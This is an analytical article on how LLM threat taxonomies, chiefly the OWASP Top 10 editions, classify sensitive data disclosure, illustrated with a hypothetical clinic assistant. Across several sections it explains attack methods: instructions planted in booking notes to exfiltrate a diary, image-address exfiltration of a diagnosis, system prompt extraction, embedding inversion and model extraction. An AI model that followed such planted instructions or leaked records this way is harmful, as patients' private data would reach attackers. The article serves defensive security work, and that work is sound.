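# How threat taxonomies for large language model services classify sensitive data disclosure

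## How an LLM service can leak data, and what a threat taxonomy does

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Businesses and public bodies build services on LLMs, from customer support to medical booking, that handle sensitive data. Disclosure happens when that data reaches someone not entitled to it, whether through an attack or by accident. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in a widely used list of LLM risks, classes a broad range of data as sensitive, including personal details, health and financial records, business secrets, passwords, legal documents, and the training methods and source code of a company's own model.

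A threat taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts threats into named categories. Several organisations publish taxonomies that apply to LLM services, and all of them include sensitive data disclosure, but they classify different things. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists risks to applications. MITRE, an American research organisation, catalogues attackers' methods in one scheme and software flaws in another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning, and a project at MIT collects risks to people and society. The same leak can therefore fall into very different categories depending on the taxonomy.

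### One request through a clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic runs an appointment assistant on its website. A patient logs in, asks to move Thursday's heart scan to next week, and asks whether to stop taking blood thinners beforehand.

That message is already health information, and the service stores it in the conversation, the record of what the patient and the assistant have written. Even without an attacker, another patient could receive it through a bug that mixes up two sessions, or a relative could see it by picking up an unlocked phone. People also type in more than a service needs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, disclosure typically starts when users accidentally enter personal data, financial data or credentials, which later appear in interactions with users.

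The clinic's software then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one response. This includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from users. The clinic's system prompt should contain nothing more sensitive than opening hours and rescheduling rules, but a careless developer may include a password for the booking system. The model could then reveal that password to any user. Usually this happens when someone deliberately tries to extract it, although a model can also quote its instructions while answering an ordinary question.

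The software may add memory, which consists of notes the service keeps between conversations. These notes are most likely to leak to someone on the same account. This can happen without an attacker, as when a father who books appointments for the whole family asks about his own scan and the assistant brings up his daughter's appointment for contraception.

To answer the question about blood thinners, the assistant needs the clinic's own guidance. Many services supply such guidance through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a store and adds them to the context window before the model answers. The software finds them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that it can look up similar ones. Embeddings look like gibberish, so an administrator may guard them less carefully than the documents. But embedding a text does not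 encrypt it, and a determined person with a copy of the embeddings and the right tools may recover part of the original. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, lists vector databases, which hold embeddings, among the places an intruder may move to after breaking in.

Retrieved documents are a more common danger. If the clinic indexed a whole shared drive, the closest match to a patient's question about heart scans and blood thinners may be a referral letter about somebody else. Once the letter is in the context window, the model may quote from it. The patient can trigger this leak by accident, though an attacker could also ask a question intended to retrieve the letter.

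The model computes its answer from its weights, the numbers set during training. Models sometimes memorise training text closely enough to reproduce it, so personal details in that text could come out to any user. This can happen without anyone trying, but extracting one particular record generally takes deliberate probing. In membership inference, an attacker works out only whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering its text. If the data came from a heart clinic, that alone reveals something about a person's heart health. The training data is also stored in ordinary files, which can be exposed to an employee or contractor with too much access, or to anyone if somebody sets the storage to public.

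To move the appointment, the model calls a tool, the booking system. A poorly designed interface returns next week's entire diary, with names and reasons for each visit, when the patient needed only the free slots. These results also go into the context window, and the patient may see some of them by accident. An attacker can do more through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the model reads, such as the notes field of a booking. The instructions might direct the model to send the diary to an outside address the attacker controls. Moving data out in this way is called exfiltration. How much an attacker can take depends on what the assistant's account is allowed to open, and MITRE warns that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

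Finally, the service writes logs, which may contain copies of nearly everything above. Support staff or an outside monitoring firm might read them, and a misconfigured database can expose them to anyone. The security vendor Indusface describes a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that required no login, so user conversations, system prompt templates, internal keys and log data could be read without tricking a model.

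The data may later be used for training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes an architecture that feeds data from daily operation back into training, continuously or at intervals. If the clinic's system works this way, Thursday's question about blood thinners becomes training data. A later model may then retain it in its weights, and deleting the logs will not remove it from there.

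### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort threats by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that data and systems stay as authorised people set them. Availability means that a service works when people need it. A stranger reading the clinic's diary would damage confidentiality, changing a booking in it would damage integrity, and a flood of junk requests that stops patients from booking would damage availability.

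Disclosure is a loss of confidentiality, but attackers often cause it by first compromising integrity. In the attack with the booking notes, planted text changes how the model behaves, which causes it to leak the diary. A taxonomy that classifies attacks by the property they damage could reasonably put this one under either confidentiality or integrity.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective. It uses "privacy" in place of confidentiality and adds "misuse" as an objective for systems that generate content. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that many attacks then appear more than once. Model poisoning (tampering with the model itself), for example, has three identifiers. Their own guide classifies attacks by technical method and records the effect on the three properties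 separately. This removes the duplicates but makes some classes very broad. Their single class for prompt injection (input that makes a model act against its developer's intentions) corresponds to six NIST entries, including prompt extraction and the leaking of information from user interactions.

### Weakness, technique, risk and harm

In one leak at the clinic, the search software doesn't check whether the logged-in patient is allowed to see a document. Someone words a question to retrieve a neighbour's referral letter, and the service returns it.

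The missing permission check is a weakness, a flaw in design or code that can make a system vulnerable. The crafted question is a technique, a method an attacker uses to reach a goal. The risk is the possibility that patients' records leak, which the clinic can weigh by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The harm is the damage somebody suffers, here the neighbour's distress on finding out who has read the letter.

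These do not always occur together. The weakness existed from the day the software went live, whether or not anyone asked the question. An honest patient who shares the neighbour's name could get the same letter without using any technique, and the neighbour would be just as upset. The remedies also differ. A developer adds the check, a monitoring team watches for suspicious questions, a manager decides whether the assistant should search referral letters at all, and someone has to telephone the neighbour about the disclosure.

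The missing check is a common type of mistake. Missing authorization ranked fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in its catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), up five places from the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. That headline uses "vulnerabilities" where MITRE's list uses "weaknesses", which is a common slip. A weakness is a type of mistake that can lead to a vulnerability, which is a concrete hole in a particular product. A public record of a vulnerability is called a CVE.

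### What people use taxonomies for

One use of a taxonomy is as a checklist for threat modelling, in which a team goes through a design before the service exists and writes down what could go wrong. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) advise teams to choose the attacker goals and techniques that matter for their industry and risk tolerance, and to design tests around them. A clinic, for example, would focus on anything involving patient records and could probably skip attacks on image classifiers.

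The categories determine what testers look for. MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its AILuminate safety benchmark on twelve hazard categories. The benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, and about half are private so that developers cannot train for them. Any such test is weakest on leaks that fit no category, because nobody will have written prompts for them.

Counting AI incidents by type requires a set of categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes MIT's taxonomy among its classification schemes. The database describes that taxonomy as having 23 detailed risk domains, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now has 24. Anyone comparing incident counts across years has to check which edition the labels came from.

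Compliance work needs precise references so that an auditor and a supplier can be sure they mean the same attack. NIST's 2025 edition therefore has an index of numbered attacks and mitigations, which Vassilev, its lead author, expects to help companies build products that check compliance. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, describes a longer-term benefit in a post for Cisco, which is better communication in a field that moves very quickly. That benefit is limited to people who share a taxonomy, because two teams that use different taxonomies' definitions of "disclosure" may misunderstand each other without noticing.

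### Ranked lists, catalogues and hierarchies

A ranked list is short and ordered, so a team with limited time knows where to start. The best-known one for LLMs is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and OWASP (2026) wrote the current edition for developers, architects and security teams. Its compilers tested practitioners' opinions against thousands of real incidents, according to the announcement by OWASP (2026), and the two disagreed sharply on the top entry, prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone, but practitioners still ranked it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the public count cannot confirm it, and an entry's rank does not measure how often the problem occurs. MITRE's list of 25 weaknesses comes closer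 to measuring frequency because it draws on the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

A catalogue meant to be complete is much longer than a Top 10. CWE has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. A threat may be missing from a Top 10 only because it ranked below tenth, but a weakness missing from CWE is a gap that someone can propose to fill. The latest version of CWE added sixteen weaknesses. Not every long scheme is meant to be complete, however. Chang and colleagues point out that NIST's long and detailed report explicitly makes no claim to be exhaustive.

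In a hierarchy, broad entries contain narrower ones. ATLAS has 16 tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques for reaching them, some with sub-techniques. Cisco's framework has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Two analysts who disagree about the details of an attack can still agree on the broader entry it belongs to. However, real attacks do not always fit under a single broad entry. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective but concede that techniques often support several. MITRE has had a similar problem with CWE, whose newest version has an "Overlaps" relation for the uncommon case of weaknesses that partly coincide.

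A scheme can take more than one form. CWE, for example, is a catalogue arranged as a hierarchy, and its Top 25 list ranks a selection of the entries.

### The main schemes and their current editions

Publishers rename and renumber their categories, so any comparison has to state which editions it uses. ATLAS changes fastest. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases. CWE has two current versions because MITRE released 4.21 alongside 5.0 for tools that cannot yet read the new format. The MIT repository has more than doubled from about 770 risk categories in August 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). NIST's report is the oldest of the five. Its intended readers include people who govern AI systems as well as those who build them, according to National Law Review's *NIST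 Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*.

| Scheme | Publisher | Current edition | What it classifies | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | 2026 edition, 3 August 2026 | Security risks to applications built on LLMs | Developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Version 2026.07, with monthly releases | Attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems | Security teams that defend AI systems |
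| Adversarial Machine Learning (AI 100-2 E2025) | NIST, written by Vassilev and colleagues | 2025 edition, March 2025 | Attacks on AI systems, by the attacker's objective, and mitigations | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |
| AI Risk Repository | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Version 4, 4 December 2025 | Risks from AI, by cause and by domain | Researchers, developers, businesses, auditors, policymakers and regulators |
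| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | MITRE | Version 5.0, 28 October 2026 | Weaknesses in software and hardware | Developers, vulnerability analysts and makers of security tools |

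## Sensitive information disclosure in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, and each has an entry called Sensitive Information Disclosure. Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. OWASP dated the next edition 18 November 2024 but labelled it 2025, and the 2026 edition followed in August 2026. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT site, Eric (2026) found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest. Another OWASP page had been offering the 2026 document for at least a week.

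Sensitive information disclosure ranked sixth in 2023 and second in both later editions. Some commentators mistakenly rank it second in all three, perhaps because prompt injection has come first every time. The table shows the 2026 list, based on a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents.

| 2026 number | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model act in ways its developer did not intend |
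| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The service exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | Bad output turns into damaging actions because the model has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or tool from outside is compromised or is not what its supplier claims |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with data that the model learns from or retrieves |
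| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough to influence a decision or an action |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts or reconstructs instructions and other context hidden from users |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the embedding store or the similarity search expose data or bring in the wrong documents |
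| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Several of the other nine can also end in a leak, so a good deal depends on how OWASP words this entry.

### How the definition changed

In 2023, OWASP described in general terms how applications can reveal sensitive information, proprietary algorithms or other confidential details through their output. The 2025 edition kept that description almost word for word and added the list of data types described earlier, from health records to a model's training methods. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine gives the scope as "confidential, regulated, privileged, or proprietary data".

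The 2026 wording classifies data by its legal or commercial status, whereas the 2025 list mostly classified it by subject. This makes the entry harder to apply without legal advice. The 2025 list includes health records whoever holds them, but a team has to know which laws apply to a record before calling it "regulated". "Privileged" is also ambiguous, because lawyers use it for information protected by rules such as those on advice to clients, while system administrators use it for information reserved for accounts with special rights. Respan's summary omits "privileged".

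A bigger change is that the 2026 definition covers more ways for data to get out. The 2023 and 2025 definitions both refer to exposure through the application's output, which most readers would take to mean the answer on the screen. The 2026 definition refers to "an unauthorized channel". Besides the answer, the channels Respan lists are the arguments a model passes to its tools, its reasoning traces (the working it writes before answering), retrieved passages, logs, telemetry, embeddings and observable properties of the computation.

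Suppose the clinic's assistant runs a web search on blood thinners and includes the patient's name in the query. The patient gets a good answer, but the search company can now link the patient's name to the drug. A broad reading of the 2025 text could count the query as output, since the model wrote it. The 2026 text covers this case directly, because the query is a tool-call argument.

The observable properties can give information away without containing any of the text. Many services store part of their computation so that they can answer repeated prompts faster, so an unusually quick reply may reveal that someone else recently sent the same prompt. Respan also mentions token length (tokens are the chunks of text a model works with) and log-probabilities, which are a model's estimates of how likely each token was. According to Respan, OWASP wants teams to apply the same classification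 and redaction rules to all these channels as to the answer itself. This is clear for logs, but teams can't redact a delay, so for timing the rule presumably means something like slowing every reply to the same pace.

Read literally, the phrase "unauthorized channel" in the 2026 definition excludes the most common kind of leak. When the clinic's assistant quotes a neighbour's referral letter, the data travels through the ordinary chat window, which is an authorised channel, but the wrong person reads it. OWASP is very unlikely to have intended this exclusion, because the typical case in Infosecurity Magazine's account is data that one user types in and the service later exposes in its interactions with users. It makes more sense to treat a channel as unauthorised whenever it delivers data to someone who shouldn't have it.

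All three editions count accidental leaks as sensitive information disclosure, even when no attacker is involved. OWASP's 2023 entry included a scenario in which an ordinary user with no bad intent receives another user's data. OWASP warned in the 2025 entry that responses "might inadvertently include confidential business information" and listed negligence in choosing training data as a cause. The typical case in the 2026 edition also starts with an accident.

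### The 2025 definition and its own examples

OWASP illustrated the 2025 entry with three scenarios. In the first, a user receives someone else's personal data because the developer did not clean the data properly. In the second, an attacker gets past the input filters and extracts sensitive information. In the third, sensitive data leaks because it was carelessly included in training. All three fit the definition because the model's output discloses the data.

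The entry's reading list includes one incident that clearly fits OWASP's definition of disclosure through a model's output and another that may not. In the first, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it began to reproduce memorised training text, including personal details. In the second, Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT. According to SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026*, the code went to OpenAI's servers and into its training pipeline. On that account, the leak happened when the engineers submitted the code, whether or not the model later output any of it. The Samsung case fits OWASP's warning to users about what they type, but it fits the definition only if the code later appeared in a response to a user.

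OWASP's prevention advice also covered more than its definition. It told developers to avoid leaking information through error messages and configuration details, which software can produce without a model. It also recommended homomorphic encryption, which protects data during processing by allowing computation without decryption. The 2026 wording therefore brings the definition closer to the advice OWASP was already giving.

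The hardest example is Proof Pudding (CVE-2019-20634), an attack on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that used machine learning to score incoming emails. The filter wrote its scores into the email headers. Two security researchers, whom OWASP credits as moohax and monoxgas, collected the scores for a large number of emails and trained their own model to predict the score from the text. Once their copy behaved enough like the original, they could use it to find which words raised or lowered a score, and write emails that the real filter was likely to let through.

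This is model extraction, which means reconstructing a model, or a working copy of it, by querying it. The filter disclosed scores, which became training data only when the researchers used them to train the copy. OWASP describes the case a little differently, saying that "disclosed training data facilitated model extraction and inversion". (Inversion means working backwards from a model to its inputs or training data.) A reader who knew only this description would probably think that someone had obtained Proofpoint's collection of emails.

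The filter was not a language model, so the example does not show an LLM leaking anything, but it is a reasonable analogy because people can copy an LLM from its answers in much the same way. The example is more troubling for how far it stretches the category. Nobody received a medical record, a password or a contract. The secret was how the filter decides, and a single score revealed almost nothing about that until it was combined with many others. If that counts as sensitive information disclosure, the entry covers any output that could help someone learn how a model works. Every output helps to some degree, and the 2025 definition sets no threshold for how much it must reveal.

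Proof Pudding would have fit more naturally in the 2023 list, which had a separate entry for model theft. OWASP has since folded that entry into Unbounded Consumption, so the case could fall under two entries in the 2025 list. It fits the 2026 wording of the disclosure entry better. A score in an email header is a by-product that the vendor never meant as a source of information for outsiders, and log-probabilities are the nearest equivalent in a language model. The term "unauthorized channel" describes both quite well, but it does not solve the problem of the missing threshold.

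### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' judgement alone, but for 2026 it also used incident data. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 had enough detail to categorise. He said this was the first time "we had enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making".

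That leaves out 1,075 records, or about 14 percent. The omission could skew the results if the vague records differ from the detailed ones. Companies that have lost customers' data often have legal reasons to publish as little as they can, so the corpus may undercount disclosure.

The vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking and the incident record one-quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this weighting because they consider the list a consensus product and think one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident record can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and ended up seventh.

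These weights are not enough to let an outsider recompute the list. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and, on incidents, no higher than eleventh, which gives

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

at best. An entry that came second on both counts would score 2 and beat it. Disclosure, where vote and incidents agreed, should then have topped the list. Since it did not, OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, perhaps scores in which the voters' margin for prompt injection was large enough to make up for its poor showing in the record.

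OWASP's count of 7,714 incidents draws on vulnerability databases, which record flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. The count therefore partly measures what researchers have chosen to look for, and it should not be read as the number of times someone was harmed. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public dataset that the GitHub user emmanuelgjr maintains, defines incidents broadly. It includes real breaches, but also published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations, the findings of red teams (people who attack a system in order to test it), and an entry for each kind of test in a well-known scanning tool. OWASP's criteria may be stricter.

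### Where the vote and the incidents agreed

The vote and the incident record corresponded closely on disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Respan adds that OWASP expresses its highest confidence in this entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by another security vendor, calls disclosure the one entry where the two sources fully agree, but later says they agree "most clearly" on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also picks out excessive agency in OWASP's press release for the list. Both claims could be right, because the two sources seem to have agreed that disclosure belonged near the top and that excessive agency should move up.

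The agreement is decent evidence that disclosure belongs near the top, but it is weaker than two independent measurements would be, because practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases. The category also covers accidents, attacks, memorised training text and copied email filters, so more records fall under it than would fall under a narrower entry.

The two sources differed on prompt injection. OWASP attributes its low incident count to teams' hard work defending against it, which Invicti says the project calls a "defense effect".

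Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This is compatible with his earlier claim if the defence that works is outside the model. For example, a clinic could let its assistant read only the logged-in patient's own bookings. Planted instructions might then fool the model completely without exposing other patients' bookings.

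An alternative explanation is that incidents involving both prompt injection and disclosure may be labelled only as disclosure. Prompt injection is mostly a means of causing other things on the list. The attack through the clinic's booking notes, for example, is both an injection and a disclosure. A classifier that had to choose one label might well choose the visible result, especially if the record does not explain how the data got out. Injection would then look rare and disclosure common, regardless of how good anyone's defences were. The dataset that emmanuelgjr maintains avoids this problem by allowing several OWASP labels on one incident. If OWASP's classifiers gave only one, part of the agreement on disclosure could result from how incidents were labelled.

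Someone could check this with fairly little effort by labelling each record in a sample of the 6,639 separately for cause and for result, then counting the injections filed under other headings. If there are many, much of the gap can be explained without a defence effect.

Testing the defence effect would require data that public databases lack, starting with the number of attempted injections. A list of incidents shows the same ten successes whether attackers tried twenty times or a million. Companies that filter prompts for many customers must have such figures. Comparing well-defended and poorly defended services that face similar attacks would be more informative. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended services should have a much higher rate of injection incidents, roughly in line with practitioners' fears. If both groups report few incidents, either attackers are not trying very hard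 or victims are not noticing, and the high ranking would need another justification. Until somebody publishes such figures, the defence effect is a plausible guess by people who know the field well.

### The same number for different threats

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different entries in different editions. The table, rearranged from Respan's comparison of the editions, shows what each number has referred to.

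| Number | 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | **Sensitive Information Disclosure** | **Sensitive Information Disclosure** |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
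| LLM06 | **Sensitive Information Disclosure** | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

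Only LLM01 has kept the same meaning in every edition, while LLM06 has had three unrelated meanings. If a supplier sends a clinic a test report on its assistant with the line "LLM06: passed", the meaning of that line depends on the edition. Under the 2023 list, it means the supplier checked whether the assistant leaks patients' data. Under the 2025 list, it means the supplier checked whether the assistant can do more than it should, such as cancelling other people's bookings. Under the 2026 list, the check is mainly about whether someone can run up an enormous bill. A clinic that uses the wrong edition could believe the assistant was tested for leaks when it wasn't.

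Some sources still use the old numbers. The SecurityElites article has 2026 in its title but uses the 2023 numbers, filing the Samsung leak under LLM06 and calling excessive agency LLM08. An explainer by the security company CrowdStrike covers version 1.1 of the list on a page that also advertises the company's 2026 threat report. The explainer names the version, so a careful reader can work out what the numbers mean.

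The renumbering is a bigger problem for anyone counting leaks over time. A search for LLM02 across several years of labelled incidents would return insecure output handling from the early records and disclosure from the later ones, and it would miss every disclosure labelled under the 2023 scheme. The change in labels could then look like a trend in incidents. In the dataset that emmanuelgjr maintains, each incident carries a bare label such as "LLM06", and users have to check the documentation to learn that the labels follow the 2025 edition.

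OWASP's full identifiers include the year, as in LLM02:2025, and Respan advises teams to record the edition with every finding. Similarly, the appendix that maps the 2026 entries to nine other frameworks states which version of each it used, according to Invicti. Citing the entry by name is simpler, since "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is the name in all three editions. The year still matters, because the 2026 entry clearly covers leaks through log files or tool calls, but it is doubtful that the 2025 entry did.

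## Where OWASP draws the line between disclosure and other risks

OWASP's 2026 disclosure entry covers logs, tool calls and timing as well as answers, so it overlaps with at least six of the other nine entries. The overlap is hard to avoid because the entries describe different parts of an event. Disclosure is a result, prompt injection is one way of causing it, excessive agency is a condition that allows it, and hidden context is a kind of content that can leak. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern one place data is stored, and improper output handling concerns one way it can leave. Unbounded consumption is mainly about cost, but OWASP also includes model cloning in that entry.

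The table gives two cases for each of the six, most of them at the clinic.

| 2026 entry | A case for this entry alone | A case that is also disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Text planted in a booking note makes the assistant cancel an appointment | Planted text makes the assistant send next week's diary to a stranger |
| Excessive Agency | The assistant misreads a request and deletes a day's bookings, which it never needed the power to do | The assistant emails a referral letter to the wrong patient, and nobody had to approve the email |
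| Hidden Context Exposure | A user extracts the names of the assistant's tools and the inputs they accept | A user extracts a system prompt that contains a password |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search returns old guidance on blood thinners beside the current version, and the assistant follows the old one | The search covers every clinic that shares the store and returns another clinic's letter |
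| Improper Output Handling | The booking system runs a database command that the model wrote, and the command erases records | A patient's browser loads an image from an address into which the model has written the patient's diagnosis |
| Unbounded Consumption | Someone sends requests that keep the model working for hours and runs up the clinic's bill | A competitor collects enough answers to train a copy of a company's private model |

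### Prompt injection and excessive agency

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines prompt injection by its effect on the model's behaviour, whether or not the person behind the input is malicious. The definition does not involve data, so an injection is also a disclosure only if the changed behaviour gives somebody information they should not have.

A leak can happen long after the injection that causes it. Invicti points out that an injection written to persistent memory or a document store outlasts the session and affects every later interaction that reads from that store. Someone could plant instructions in the clinic's documents in March, and the assistant might leak nothing until a patient's question retrieves them in May. An investigator who read only the May conversation could easily record a disclosure and miss the injection.

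OWASP concedes that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by a company that teaches hacking skills. OWASP therefore suggests checking each design for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The clinic's assistant has all three if it can open the diary, reads notes that patients write and can call web addresses. Removing any one blocks the most damaging attacks. Without web access, for example, planted text could still confuse the assistant but could not make it send the diary to an attacker's server.

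This check is good at catching theft but much worse at catching accidental disclosure. The assistant showed a patient the neighbour's referral letter without any untrusted content or outside connection, so a service could pass the check and still disclose records every day.

OWASP divides excessive agency into three forms, and HackerDNA gives an example of each. A tool has excessive functionality if it can do more than the task requires, such as a document reader that can also delete documents. An account has excessive permissions if it can change data but the feature using it only reads data. A model has excessive autonomy if it can take an irreversible step without human approval.

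The first two examples are about changing or deleting things, which leaves some doubt about whether reading too much also counts. It should, because an assistant that needs only the free slots but can open the whole diary has more permission than its job requires. A practical test is whether narrower rights would have prevented the leak while still letting the assistant do its work. Limiting the clinic's tool to free slots passes this test, so a leaked diary belongs under both entries. But if a patient asks about their own scan and a relative reads the answer over their shoulder, the leak is disclosure alone, because the assistant needed that record to reply.

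### Vector stores, rendered output and model cloning

The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses applies wherever similarity search sits between a data source and the prompt. Under this entry, HackerDNA includes document retrieval, agents' memory, and caches that reuse an old answer when a new question is similar enough. The boundary depends on how engineers built the system. If the clinic's assistant had found the neighbour's letter by looking up a surname in an ordinary database, this entry would not apply.

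A search can leak information even when it returns no documents. When several customers share one store, the software often searches everything and then removes the results that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose two clinics share a store, and someone at one of them searches for a named person together with a rare disease. No document appears, but the page shows that three results were hidden. The searcher has good reason to think that the other clinic is treating this person. Similarity scores and response times can reveal the same kind of information. The 2026 disclosure entry covers these leaks too, since it includes observable properties of the computation.

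In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, OWASP previously put leaks between users who share a vector database under the same heading as errors that arise when two sources contradict each other. These problems are quite different, because a contradiction about the dose of a drug could hurt someone badly without revealing any data.

Whether a flaw belongs in this category depends heavily on where it occurs. OWASP mentions an authentication flaw in Milvus, an open-source vector database, under vector weaknesses because of what the database stores, although broken login checks are a long-standing problem in software generally. According to GCVE's public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), an attacker without a login could bypass every authentication check in one Milvus component and gain full administrative control. The attacker could then read, modify or delete data. Reading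 it would be disclosure, planting false documents would be data poisoning, and deleting it would mainly damage availability.

Invicti reports that the 2026 edition's entry on improper output handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in an answer. In the image attack, an attacker plants text instructing the model to end its answer with a picture whose web address points to the attacker's server. The model writes the patient's diagnosis into that address. The patient's browser requests the picture as soon as the answer appears, which sends the diagnosis to the attacker. The patient doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken image.

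The model writes the same text whether or not this attack succeeds. If the clinic's website blocked pictures from unknown addresses, only the patient, who is entitled to the diagnosis, would see it. The website's careless handling turns the answer into a disclosure, so both labels are accurate.

Model cloning fits less well under unbounded consumption. Invicti quotes OWASP's 2026 description of attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", but neither kind of cloning in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* requires the attacker's costs to be negligible. In one, the attacker collects enough of the model's answers to rebuild part of it or imitate it. In the other, the attacker uses the model to generate training data and fine-tunes a different model on that data until the two are functionally equivalent.

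Cloning a model and running up its owner's computing bill both take many queries, which is presumably why OWASP put them in the same category, since a usage limit slows down both. But a competitor who clones a model and pays full price for every query takes away the owner's advantage of having a model nobody else has, without leaving an unpaid computing bill. Someone can also copy the file of weights from a badly secured server without making any queries.

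OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide called the AI Exchange, divides these threats differently, into sensitive data extraction, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion. This is clearer because an owner can tell from the label whether they have lost data, a model or money.

### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The 2026 entry on hidden context replaced one on system prompts. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* described the risk that instructions to a model might also contain sensitive information that nobody meant users to discover. That made the entry nearly a special case of disclosure, limited to the system prompt. But OWASP also wrote that disclosure of the prompt itself "does not present the real risk". It thought the real risk came from underlying problems, such as stored passwords or access rules that only the model enforced.

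The 2026 entry has a wider scope and a clearer threshold. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, lists the system prompt, developers' instructions, retrieved policy text, and descriptions of tools the model can call as hidden context. Exposure occurs when an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs any of this. It matters for security when the context contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. The disclosure entry would benefit from a similar threshold.

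The word "infers" matters because users can learn a rule without seeing it. A patient who is repeatedly refused when trying to move an appointment less than a day away learns the clinic's rule from the refusals. OWASP had already warned in 2025 that attackers could almost certainly work out many of a system's restrictions this way.

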